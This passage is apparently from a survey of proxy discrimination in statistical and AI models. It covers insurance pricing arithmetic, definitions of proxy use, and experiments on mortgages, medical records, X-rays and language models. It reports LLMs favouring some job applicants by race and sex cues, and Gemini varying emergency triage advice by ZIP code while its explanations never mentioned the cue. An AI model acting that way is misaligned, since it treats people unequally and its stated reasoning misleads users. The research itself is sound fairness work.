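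In this example, the base cost is £100, β is £5 and γ is £20. The group makes up 60% of the area's residents and 10% of people elsewhere, so δ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The blind model's coefficient is therefore £5 + (£20 × 0.5) = £15. The table assumes 1,000 customers, 200 of them in the area.

| | Customers | Expected cost | Blind price | Price with ethnicity averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, in the area | 120 | £125 | £117 | £109 |
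| Non-member, in the area | 80 | £105 | £117 | £109 |
| Member, elsewhere | 80 | £120 | £102 | £104 |
| Non-member, elsewhere | 720 | £100 | £102 | £104 |
| Average for members | 200 | £123.00 | £111.00 | £107.00 |
| Average for non-members | 800 | £100.50 | £103.50 | £104.50 |

The blind price spreads the group's £20 surcharge over everyone in the area. Because 60% of residents are members, each resident pays £12 of it, including the 80 who don't belong to the group, while members elsewhere pay only £2. Leaving ethnicity out still narrows the gap between the two groups' average prices from £22.50 to £7.50. The model contains only a base price and one coefficient, with no estimate of anyone's ethnicity. An engineer inspecting it would see an unremarkable £15 charge for living in the area.

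In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie apply the same formula to an invented group of 100 defendants, half Black and half white. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. With race in the regression, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33.0 points. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points. Black defendants make up 73% of those with a record and 22% of those without one, so δ is about 0.505. Multiplying δ by 33.0 gives the extra 16.6 points, apart from rounding. Yang and Dobbie stress that the formula is arithmetic and holds whether or not the regression has identified what causes people to miss court.

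The result extends beyond straight-line models. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write the blind price as an average of the prices the insurer would charge if it knew the attribute. Each price is weighted by the probability that the customer has that value of the attribute, given their other data. In the example, someone in the area has a 60% chance of being a member, so the blind price is (0.6 × £125) + (0.4 × £105) = £117. The insurer doesn't have to calculate the 60%. As *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) observes, the inference is implicit in the definition of the blind price. Any model that predicts cost accurately from the remaining inputs will end up near £117.

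### Estimating with the attribute and then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy that keeps the contested variable but removes its proxy effect. As Yang and Dobbie describe it, the modeller first estimates the regression with the protected attribute included, which gives coefficients of £5 for the area and £20 for membership. To set prices, the modeller then uses each customer's real area but gives everyone the average value for membership. A fifth of all customers are members, so everyone pays £4 (0.2 × £20), and people in the area pay £5 more.

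The last column of the table gives the resulting prices. Members and non-members with the same address still pay the same, but living among members no longer costs extra. The groups' average prices still differ by £2.50 because members more often live in the area where costs are higher for other reasons.

Pope and Sydnor claimed that their method is more accurate than banning the contested variable outright, and this holds in the example. The mean squared difference between the price and the customer's expected cost is 48 for the blind price, 64 with ethnicity averaged out, and 84 if the insurer ignores the area and charges everyone £105. The blind price is the most accurate that an insurer can get from the area alone, so any correction makes it less accurate.

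Residents of the area cost the insurer £117 on average but pay £109, while everyone else costs £102 and pays £104. This mismatch is a commercial problem as well as a statistical one, because a competitor using blind prices could take the customers outside the area and leave the first insurer with those on whom it loses money. Lindholm and colleagues list this as an open question. A rule that applied to the whole market would reduce the problem.

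The weights are usually the groups' shares of all customers, but an insurer could justify others, for instance to make total premiums match total costs. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) makes the correction differently. In its example, male policyholders are riskier than female ones, and as a customer's other risk factors get worse, the premium moves towards the men's price and eventually exceeds it.

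Averaging out the attribute also does not correct any unfairness in the other inputs. In Yang and Dobbie's example, the blind model predicts an average risk of 67% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants. The correction changes these figures to 64% and 37%. A large gap remains because Black defendants more often have a criminal record, and the method treats the record's own coefficient as legitimate even if discriminatory policing produced some of the records.

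Finally, the remedy requires data on the attribute. A company that has never recorded ethnicity can't estimate γ, so it can't separate the £5 from the other £10.

### How weak signals combine

Besides a customer's area, a company may know their shopping habits, phone model, payment method and much else, and each may be slightly more common in one ethnic group than in others. Suppose a tenth of customers belong to a group, and there are five signals, each twice as likely to occur in a member as in a non-member. If the signals are independent within each group, then under Bayes' rule each signal that is present doubles the odds of membership.

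The odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. With each of the five signals, the probability rises, to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and finally 78%, when the odds are 32 to 9 (a probability of 32/41). Four signals together would justify a guess that the customer is a member, though no single one would.

Few customers have all five signals, though, so the signals can be convincing about a few individuals and still miss most of the group. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 10,000 members of the group, and each signal occurs in 40% of members and 20% of others. Only about 102 members have all five signals, along with 29 non-members. A missing signal is evidence against membership, and once that is counted, the best guess is "member" only for people with at least four signals. This rule identifies 870 members, or 9% of them, and mislabels 605 other people.

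With fifty such signals, the best rule would correctly identify about 84% of members and mislabel 1.4% of non-members. Large datasets therefore raise more concern than a postcode alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example of a combination of signals that can reveal gender.

Real signals usually add less than this, because they overlap. Housing tenure, household size and neighbourhood type are related even among members of the same ethnic group, so someone who already knows the neighbourhood type learns less from the other two. If five signals always occurred together, they would amount to one signal and the probability would stop at 18%. If each signal after the first were only 1.2 times as likely in members as in non-members, given the earlier ones, five signals would raise the probability to about 32%. An analyst who multiplies the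 odds as though the signals were independent will be overconfident.

A combination of inputs occasionally predicts an attribute better than any one of them does alone. For example, the language a person speaks at home is much more informative about whether they are an immigrant once we know which country the home is in (Tschantz, 2022, *What is Proxy Discrimination?*). An auditor who checks inputs one at a time can miss such a proxy.

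### When training rewards reconstruction

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors in predicting a target, such as default or the cost of claims, so inferring ethnicity helps only if it improves those predictions. For it to do so, the inputs must carry some information about ethnicity, and ethnicity must predict the target beyond what the other inputs already predict (γ is not zero in the regression).

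Lindholm and colleagues constructed an example in which a protected attribute is easy to predict but an insurer gains nothing by predicting it. The imaginary insurer records two independent risk factors, whose correlations with the attribute are 0.1 and 0.9. Together they account for 82% of the variation in the attribute. But the expected claim depends only on the weakly correlated factor, so the best price is the same whether or not the insurer knows the attribute. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states the general rule that the blind price and the averaged-out price are the same if the attribute adds no information about claims once the other data are known.

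This price still fails three standard tests of group fairness, including the simplest, which requires prices to be unrelated to the attribute. The risk factor that determines the price has a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute, so one group pays slightly more on average. Lindholm and colleagues found the failures puzzling and took them as a reason to doubt the tests for insurance. A less puzzling reading is that the tests measure disparity, which a model can produce without reconstructing the attribute. Under British law, the insurer might still have to justify that disparity.

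In practice the condition is easy to meet, because companies rarely measure everything that matters. Jerrim found, for example, that a neighbourhood deprivation score misses part of the income gap between ethnic groups. If poorer families miss more payments, a lender that relies on the score can improve its predictions with any input that reveals ethnicity. If the lender measured income directly, knowing ethnicity would improve its predictions much less.

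Past discrimination may also have tainted the outcome that a model learns to predict, as Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) note in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Suppose a lender trains a model to imitate loan officers who turned away members of one ethnic group more often than equally reliable applicants from other groups. Ethnicity then predicts the officers' decisions even though it doesn't predict repayment, so the model can imitate those decisions more accurately if it reconstructs ethnicity from other data.

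Whether a model can reproduce an attribute it was never given also depends on the type of model. Tschantz describes an attribute that equals the product of two inputs. A model that can only add up its inputs is unlikely to reproduce it well, while a more flexible model could do so exactly. Researchers can use controlled experiments to check whether trained models reproduce an attribute when their inputs and type make it possible.

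### Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use

In the pricing example, it is easy to see where the group's surcharge went. A large model has many intermediate steps, so anyone looking for proxies needs a rule about which steps count. Datta and colleagues look for a step whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changes the final output when it is changed.

Association runs from 0, where a step in the model's calculation and the attribute are unrelated, to 1, where each can be worked out exactly from the other. Influence is the chance that the output would change if the step's result came from a different person, chosen at random. For the insurer's blind price, the association between area and ethnicity is 0.12 and the influence of area on the price is 0.32. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds the auditor sets.

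Under Datta and colleagues' definition, a proxy and the protected attribute must each predict the other. A full postcode may predict ethnicity well, but ethnicity is a poor predictor of which of 1.8 million postcodes someone lives in, so the postcode scores low on association. A step that sorts postcodes into "mostly Asian" and "other" can score high. Datta and colleagues want this result because almost any rich set of inputs predicts a protected attribute, and banning all such inputs would rule out most machine learning. By their definition, the bank that lends in two suburbs with different racial makeups is not using a proxy, even though its ZIP codes reveal race.

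Their hardest case is a bank that lends in white areas and disguises this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline. Its offers can then be unrelated to race overall. But the program still contains a step that separates white areas from Black ones, and its decisions depend on that step, so the definition counts this as proxy use.

Finding that step requires the program itself. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

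- a model that takes the protected attribute as an input, and whose output depends on it, counts as using it;
- replacing the attribute with other inputs that predict it perfectly doesn't change the verdict;
- adding an input that the model ignores doesn't change the verdict either;
- a model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute doesn't count as using it.

The effect of a calculation that replaces an input can cancel out elsewhere in the model, so this definition of proxy use depends on how the program is written. Two programs that give every customer the same answer can therefore be judged differently on whether they use a proxy. The detection method requires both the program's code and a dataset that records the protected attribute, so it doesn't help an auditor who has neither.

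Yeom and colleagues adapted the definition to linear regression. They allow a step to include any fraction of each input's contribution, such as 70% of one and all of another. In one example, the first input has too little association with the attribute to be a proxy and the second has too little influence, but a combination of the two meets both thresholds. They also let the auditor exempt an input whose use the business can justify.

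Datta and colleagues argue that a program discriminates by proxy only if it uses a proxy and a human expert decides that this particular use is inappropriate. American law, for example, doesn't treat hairstyle as a proxy for race even when the two are highly correlated, and a business necessity can excuse the use of other proxies.

### Where the definitions disagree

Tschantz compared this definition with others and concluded that none is clearly correct. The definitions draw on a common set of conditions: the variable can predict the protected attribute, which Tschantz calls capacity; the model uses the variable but not the attribute itself; outcomes differ between groups; the variable causes that difference; and the model uses the variable because of its link with the attribute, or because the attribute is unavailable. For Tschantz, the case for calling something proxy discrimination gets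 stronger as more of these conditions hold, with no firm cutoff.

Tschantz objects to the requirement that the association run both ways. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals a customer's sex, but sex doesn't reveal the locker number, so the number is not a proxy under Datta and colleagues' definition. This is odd, since a proxy is meant to predict the attribute. Datta and colleagues replied that the locker number can yield a proxy, because a program can use it to work out the locker room. The disagreement is largely about what to call the raw variable. It matters little to an auditor who can see the steps inside the model, but an auditor who has only a list of inputs has more reason to prefer Tschantz's usage.

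A more important disagreement is about why the variable is useful. A test for the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia is associated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is looking for the gene. Tschantz finds it strange to call this proxy discrimination, however strong the association. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz avoid the problem by requiring that the variable be useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with the protected group.

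If members of the ethnic group cost the insurer no more than anyone else, the area's coefficient would fall from £15 to the £5 that reflects a real difference in local costs. Datta and colleagues' two measures would remain 0.12 and 0.32, because the area would still be associated with ethnicity and the price would still depend on the area. Their technical test cannot distinguish a charge for local costs from one that mostly reconstructs a surcharge on an ethnic group, so the human expert has to make that distinction. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, only the £15 charge is proxy discrimination.

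*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) argues against defining a proxy in terms of a particular prediction task. It criticises a definition it attributes to the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its association with a group. Applying that definition requires outcome data, and the same feature can be a proxy for one task but not another. For a product like Mosaic, which its makers sell for many purposes, a measure of how well the codes predict ethnicity is useful before anyone knows the task, but that measure can't show what a particular lender's model does with the codes.

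Other accounts rely on cause and effect. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) defines a proxy as something that the protected attribute influences, and tests for discrimination by checking whether intervening to change the proxy would change the prediction. Tschantz gives a counterexample in which an employer that wants to avoid staff with high medical costs asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low costs, so willingness is a workable proxy for low costs even though neither causes the other.

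There is also disagreement about whether proxy discrimination requires anyone to be worse off. Datta and colleagues' disguised bank uses a proxy even though its offers are unrelated to race. Tschantz describes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy as acting only when overall outcomes differ, so it would not normally bring a disparate impact case on such figures. People who object to employers doing indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly will side with Datta and colleagues, while people who object mainly to the harm will look at the outcomes. Yeom and colleagues give a reason not to rely on outcomes alone. If a police force lowers the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged race until the averages match, the members whose scores it didn't change are no better off.

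An analyst can use the omitted-variable calculation to try to separate the £5 charge from the £15 one, by adding ethnicity to the regression and checking whether the area's coefficient falls. Tschantz points out that the result can depend on the fitting method. Ridge regression, a common method, splits the weight equally between two variables that predict the target equally well. Each variable's coefficient then falls when the other is added, so each appears to be a proxy for the other. The analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which variable is the proxy.

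## Controlled experiments on models that lack the attribute

A researcher who holds data on a protected characteristic can train a model without it, then use the withheld data to check what the model did. Researchers have done this with mortgages, medical records and chest X-rays. To test language models that others have already trained, they change a cue in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

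### Mortgage default with and without race

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2022) examined how racial groups would fare if mortgage lenders moved from ordinary statistics to machine learning. It used 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013, linked to each borrower's race and whether they fell 90 days behind on payments within three years. The models received income, credit score, loan size relative to the property's value, loan terms and state, but not race or any more precise location.

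The older method was a logistic regression with income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio grouped into bands. The newer one was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can detect combinations of inputs that a regression misses.

This extra flexibility can hurt a group in two ways. The risk of default may be higher at both extremes of some input, so a flexible model fits that curve and raises its predictions at both ends. A group with many members at the extremes then loses on average, although race has nothing to do with the curve. Alternatively, risk may follow a straight line, but with the group's members defaulting more often at every point along it. A flexible model without race will again raise its predictions at the extremes, because the group's members are concentrated there. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation. Both cases can produce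 the same curve, so an engineer couldn't tell them apart by looking at the model.

To separate them, the researchers added race to the models' inputs. If the forest's advantage came mainly from inferring race, a regression that received race directly should gain most of that advantage. The table uses AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

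| | Predicting default, without race | Predicting default, with race | Predicting whether the borrower is Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with bands | 0.8569 | 0.8573 | 0.7485 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 | 0.7527 |

Adding race to the regression raised its AUC by 0.0004. Switching to the forest without race raised it by 0.0065, roughly 16 times as much, so most of the improvement came from the forest's flexibility. The split depends on the accuracy measure. For precision, the share of predicted defaults that are real, race and its interactions with other inputs accounted for 31% of the gain in one version of the calculation.

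The regression predicted race about as well as the random forest did from the same loan data. Their AUCs were nearly the same, although the forest explained 8.1% of the variation, compared with 6.2% for the regression. Fuster and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the forest "strikingly better" at predicting race.

They then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates from each model's predictions. The forest raised the share of Black applicants who could get a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%, but it also raised the interest rates they paid. On average, Black borrowers paid 0.105 percentage points more than white non-Hispanic borrowers under the regression and 0.150 points more under the forest, an increase of over 40% in the gap.

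A model can thus widen a disparity even when little of its extra accuracy comes from inferring race. The decomposition doesn't measure how much inferring race contributed to the wider gap, because it divides up accuracy, not prices. Fewer than 1% of these borrowers defaulted, so a model could noticeably shift prices between groups with hardly any effect on its average accuracy.

### Race in medical records

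The theory of redundant encoding suggests that a large enough set of ordinary data will reveal a protected attribute almost perfectly. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, using the primary care records of 5.2 million American patients who had reported their race or ethnicity. They trained random forests to predict it, starting with statistics on how common the patient's first name, surname and neighbourhood are in each racial group. They then added age, sex, marital status, language, insurance, frequency of visits, allergies, vital signs, 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 procedure codes, bringing the final model to 1,232 features. They chose many of the diagnosis codes because earlier studies linked them to racial disparities or because they correlated with race in the training data, which should have made the task easier.

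The additional data helped only a little. With names and neighbourhoods alone, the model identified 40.1% of Black patients, and 74.2% of the people it labelled Black were Black. With all the data, those figures rose to 44.2% and 78.8%. Black patients made up 9% of the sample. In a similar population of 100,000, the model would identify about 370 more of the 9,000 Black patients with the additional data, but would still miss over 5,000.

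This is far worse than the 84% achieved with fifty independent signals in the invented town. Medical records contain overlapping data, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure and a blood pressure reading, and many diagnoses are only slightly more common in one racial group than in another.

The average gain was small, but the added data roughly doubled the share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients that the model could identify. These patients were 0.47% of the sample. Insurance and visit records accounted for the largest part of the increase. An analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this increase, because three-quarters of the patients were white.

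Many models used by businesses also have no access to names. When Cheng and colleagues removed names and neighbourhoods, the remaining features together approached the accuracy of those two but never reached it. Medical records therefore carry a fair amount of information about race, but they add little for someone who already has a name and address.

Other data can reveal a protected characteristic better than location does. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than ZIP codes did. A lender that deletes only the ZIP code may therefore keep the stronger proxy for race.

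Cheng and colleagues trained their models to predict race, so their results don't show whether a model with another target would infer race and use it. If the target were the cost of treatment, for example, training would favor reconstructing race only if that improved the model's predictions.

### Training on discriminatory labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on models that never received the protected attribute. The experiments used seven public datasets and eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The researchers corrupted the training data in controlled ways, left the test data unchanged, and measured how the two groups fared.

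The main measure is the gap in error rates between groups. In the income data, for example, it is the share of men earning over $50,000 whom the model correctly identifies, minus the same share for women.

The first experiment removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Even removing all of them changed the gap by seven percentage points or less in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the comparison of men and women in the income data, where the gap grew from 8 points to 21. This is surprising because people often blame unfair models on a shortage of data about minorities. However, the experiment tested only shortages in the training data, and the datasets are standard research examples.

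Next they introduced label bias by recording truly favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group as unfavourable, as a prejudiced loan officer might do to reliable applicants. The table shows the gap with the original labels, with a fifth of the group's favourable labels reversed, and with all of them reversed. It also gives the AUC of a separate model that predicted the protected attribute from the other inputs, which measures how strong the proxies were.

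| What the model predicts | Groups | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, a fifth reversed | Gap, all reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, from X-rays | Men, women | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 | 48 |
| Income | Married, unmarried | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low violent crime rate | White, other | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income | Men, women | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, from photographs | Light, dark skin | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
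| Credit risk | Over 25, 25 and under | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending | White, Black | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment | White, other | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Reversing the labels had a large effect where the other inputs predicted the group well, and little or none in the last two rows, where they predicted it poorly. A model can reproduce a bias against women only if its inputs distinguish women from men. With weak proxies, it can't separate the people whose labels are wrong from similar people whose labels are right, so it becomes less likely to predict a favourable outcome for either group. Consistent with this, the model trained on the employment data identified fewer of the advantaged group's favourable outcomes as the researchers reversed more labels.

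Because there were only eight comparisons, and the datasets differed in more than the strength of their proxies, the researchers also ran tests within single datasets. In the income and employment data, they removed the input most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining inputs could no longer predict the attribute. The same reversed labels did less damage as the proxies got weaker, which is good evidence that the models were using the proxies to reproduce the bias.

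With the original labels, the X-ray data had the strongest proxies but a gap of only one point, while the reoffending data had weak proxies and a gap of 17 points. An auditor who ranked these models by how well their inputs predict the group would have started with the X-ray model, even though its gap was the smallest.

The reversed labels were extreme, and real prejudice is rarely so consistent. But such bias would probably be harder to detect in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers had a test set with the original labels. A lender that checks its model against the same officers' decisions would count the bias it reproduced as accuracy.

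### Probes and interventions

The experiments so far predict an attribute from a model's inputs or change its training data. Researchers can also examine the internal state of a finished model in two main ways, and people often confuse their results.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal state. Researchers run cases with known attributes through the model, record the numbers at some layer, and fit a formula that predicts the attribute from them. For a linear probe the formula is

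p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of internal numbers for one person, w·h is a weighted sum of them, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the person belongs to the group. The model itself stays the same. If the probe predicts well for people outside its training data, the model encodes the attribute at that layer.

An intervention changes the internal state, or one of the inputs, keeps everything else fixed, and measures what happens to the output:

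effect = f(h′) − f(h)

Here f is the rest of the model's calculation, h is the original state and h′ is the altered one.

A hypothetical X-ray model calculates two internal numbers: u, which measures signs of fluid in the lungs, and v, which responds to breast tissue and equals 1 for 90% of women and 0 for 90% of men. One version scores the risk of disease as 2u and another as 2u + 0.5v. In both versions, a probe would predict a patient's sex correctly 90% of the time. Changing v from 1 to 0 leaves the first score unchanged and lowers the second by 0.5, so the intervention, unlike the probe, shows that the second version uses v.

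Neural networks often contain information that doesn't affect their outputs, because training may not remove it. An early layer of an image model, for instance, still contains most of the image, so a powerful probe at that layer may be recognising the patient's sex itself. Researchers usually keep probes simple for this reason. But a simple probe can miss an attribute that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a poor score doesn't prove that the attribute is absent.

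Interventions have problems too. In the second version of the X-ray model, v may also reflect body size, which could matter for reading the image. Changing v shows that the output depends on v, but not which of the things v measures is responsible. The change may also put the model in a state that no real patient would produce, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. And if the model stores the same information in two places, changing one may have no effect even though the model uses that information. A positive result from a careful intervention is still much better evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe is.

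### Chest X-rays

The best-known case of data unexpectedly encoding a protected characteristic comes from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Clinical experts often can't identify race from the same images. Variables that seemed likely to explain the result, such as body mass index, predicted race only slightly better than chance.

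Models predict race better from some other kinds of medical data than from others. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which models distinguished Black from white patients using clinical notes, with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians couldn't do so from the same notes. They also cite a study of heart ultrasound in which models identified age and sex but couldn't reliably predict race. Their apparent success at predicting race changed with the mix of ages and sexes in the data.

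Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their result is mainly about what the images contain. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) used two large public X-ray collections to examine whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race, and whether it uses that information.

One common test, in effect a probe, replaces the final layer of a disease-prediction network and trains only the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues argued that success on this test alone can't establish that the network's disease predictions use race. The new layer learns its own weights, so it may rely on features that the original final layer ignored.

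Alongside the test, they inspected whether the features that separated sick from healthy patients also separated racial groups. They also resampled the test data to correct for differences between the groups in their make-up and in how common disease was. This reduced the differences in error rates but did not eliminate them, so part of the model's apparent fault came from differences between the patients. These methods narrow down the possibilities, but they are observational and don't show what would happen if someone changed the racial information inside the network.

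The X-ray experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* used sex as the attribute. The gap between men and women was 1 point for the disease model trained on the original labels and 48 points for the one trained on fully reversed labels. Sex was equally easy to predict in both cases because the images were the same, but using it helped the model match only the reversed labels.

The one-point gap doesn't prove that the first model didn't use sex. It might, for example, have used sex to adjust for differences in anatomy, and so performed equally well on men's and women's X-rays. Using a protected attribute can make a model more or less fair, which is a further reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence of discrimination.

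### Language models and job applicants

A CV may give a language model that screens job applicants strong hints of their race and sex, even without a field for either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied these hints while keeping qualifications the same, and asked commercial and open models whom to interview.

In simple test prompts, an instruction to avoid bias removed most differences between groups. The differences returned when Karvonen and Marks added realistic detail, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the strongest candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Some models also responded to subtler cues, such as the college an applicant had attended, with no sign of this in their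 written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions associated with race and sex in the open models' internal state, and neutralised them while the models assessed applicants. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. Changing the cue in the CV had already shown that it affected the decisions. Neutralising the directions showed that it did so largely through information the models had associated with race and sex, which a probe could not have shown. Customers of commercial models can't normally repeat this test because it requires access to the model's internal state.

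The direction of the bias shows the risk of assuming which group a model will favour. An auditor who tested only for worse treatment of Black applicants and women would have passed these models.

### The same symptoms with different ZIP codes

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, ran the test closest to a postcode case. Wong asked three of the cheaper models of mid-2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, whether an imaginary patient should go to an emergency room, book a doctor's appointment or manage at home. The patient always reported two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea on most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can indicate raised pressure inside the skull and warrant urgent assessment whoever has them.

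In one part of the experiment, the patient stated a social or economic fact. Gemini sent 23% of patients to the emergency room when they said they lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and 73% when they said they lived in public housing on the edge of town. Claude sent 63% of those who said they had private insurance from a job in finance, and 100% of those who said they were uninsured. GPT's rates showed no clear pattern. They ranged only from 87% to 100%, and the lowest was for a patient with two jobs and no insurance. Each figure comes from 30 answers.

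In the other part, the patient gave only a ZIP code. Wong chose one richer and one poorer ZIP code in each of six places and asked Gemini about each 150 times.

| Place | Median income, richer ZIP | Sent to emergency room | Median income, poorer ZIP | Sent to emergency room | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $158,677 | 60.7% | $24,086 | 76.7% | 16.0 |
| Washington | $140,996 | 63.3% | $58,296 | 76.0% | 12.7 |
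| San Francisco Bay Area | $242,006 | 58.0% | $52,049 | 70.7% | 12.7 |
| Houston | $229,267 | 58.0% | $39,211 | 68.0% | 10.0 |
| Philadelphia | $99,644 | 72.0% | $31,034 | 82.0% | 10.0 |
| Chicago | $125,675 | 70.0% | $34,030 | 77.3% | 7.3 |

Overall, Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from the poorer ZIP codes to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from the richer ones, a gap of 11.4 points. The rate was higher for the poorer ZIP codes in all six places. When Wong repeated the test with a setting that makes the model's answers less random, the overall gap was 11.9 points, and the rate was higher for the poorer ZIP codes everywhere except Philadelphia.

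The gaps differ between cities by no more than one would expect from chance with 150 answers per code, so there is no reason to think Gemini treats New York differently from Chicago. Among the richer codes, the share sent to the emergency room falls steadily from 72% to 58% as median income rises from about $100,000 to over $200,000, a pattern Wong doesn't discuss. The poorer codes show no such trend. Six codes are too few to be sure of the pattern, but it is what one would expect if Gemini were responding to something closely related to affluence.

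Because only the ZIP code changed, the experiment shows that Gemini's advice depended on it, but not that income was the reason. Wong didn't control for racial composition or population density, and several of the poorer areas, including West Garfield Park in Chicago and Ward 7 in Washington, have mostly Black residents. The gap could reflect inferred income, inferred race, the number of hospitals nearby or a mixture of these. A better test would compare equally poor areas with different racial make-ups.

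Claude's gap was −0.1 points. GPT's was 2.0 points, but it had the expected direction in only two of the six places. Wong concludes that neither model reliably responded to the ZIP code. The figures also suggest another explanation, that both models were already sending almost everyone to the emergency room. Wong reports a p-value of 0.31 for Claude, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise by chance 31% of the time if the codes made no difference. With 480 answers on each side and referral rates around 70%, a gap of 0.1 points would have had a p-value of about 0.97. For so small a gap, a p-value as low as 0.31 requires nearly all the answers to have been the same. The same reasoning puts GPT's referral rate at roughly 98%.

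The rates were already so high that a poorer ZIP code could hardly have raised them, but a richer one could have lowered them, as private insurance did for Claude. The results therefore show that a ZIP code was too weak a cue to change these two models' answers about alarming symptoms. Less clear-cut symptoms might give a different result. Wong tried abdominal symptoms in a pilot, but every patient went to the emergency room, so the pilot was uninformative.

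Wong suggests that Gemini sends poorer patients to the emergency room as the safer choice because it infers that they will struggle to get a follow-up appointment. This could be sensible for an uninsured American, since emergency departments must treat people who can't pay. It is harder to defend when the only evidence of poverty is a ZIP code, because inferring a patient's circumstances from those of their area is an ecological fallacy. It also doesn't justify sending patients from rich areas with the same dangerous symptoms to the emergency room less than two-thirds of the time.

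Gemini's explanations don't show why its advice differed. Wong searched 2,100 of its answers to patients who gave a ZIP code, a larger set than the 1,800 in the main comparison, and none mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the code itself. They listed the same clinical warning signs whatever the advice. In the part of the experiment with stated facts, Gemini also rated the symptoms as almost equally severe for everyone, between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10, while its referral rate ranged from 23% to 73%. A reviewer would have found each individual answer medically reasonable, and the difference appeared only when Wong counted the recommendations.

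Wong also told the models to judge urgency without regard to occupation, insurance or where the patient lives. This eliminated the difference in Claude's judgments between patients with different stated circumstances and cut Gemini's ZIP code gap to 5.8 points. Gemini's gap narrowed in five places but widened in the Bay Area. As with Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts, an instruction that works in one test may not work in another.

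Wong, the study's only author, tested a single set of symptoms and chose the ZIP codes by hand. The result for Gemini is solid for that patient and those twelve codes. It would take many more scenarios to establish how often a postcode affects language models' responses in other medical cases or other countries.

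## Observations of deployed systems in policing, insurance, energy and advertising

Wong could vary a patient's ZIP code because anyone can send Gemini a prompt. Police forces and insurers seldom let outsiders experiment on their systems, so most evidence about how they use postcode data comes from freedom of information requests, test quotes and court cases. Advertising platforms are easier to study, because a researcher can sign up as a customer.

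### A custody tool with two residential codes

Durham Constabulary, the police force for County Durham and Darlington in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at Cambridge University. HART forecast whether people under arrest would offend over the next two years, and how seriously. Urwin (2016) defines its three forecasts in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. High risk meant a serious offence, moderate risk a less serious one, and low risk no offence.

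The forecasts helped custody officers decide whom to offer Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme. People who completed it avoided prosecution, but only those forecast to be at moderate risk were eligible. An input that raised someone's forecast could therefore help them, by moving them from low to moderate risk, or harm them, by moving them from moderate to high.

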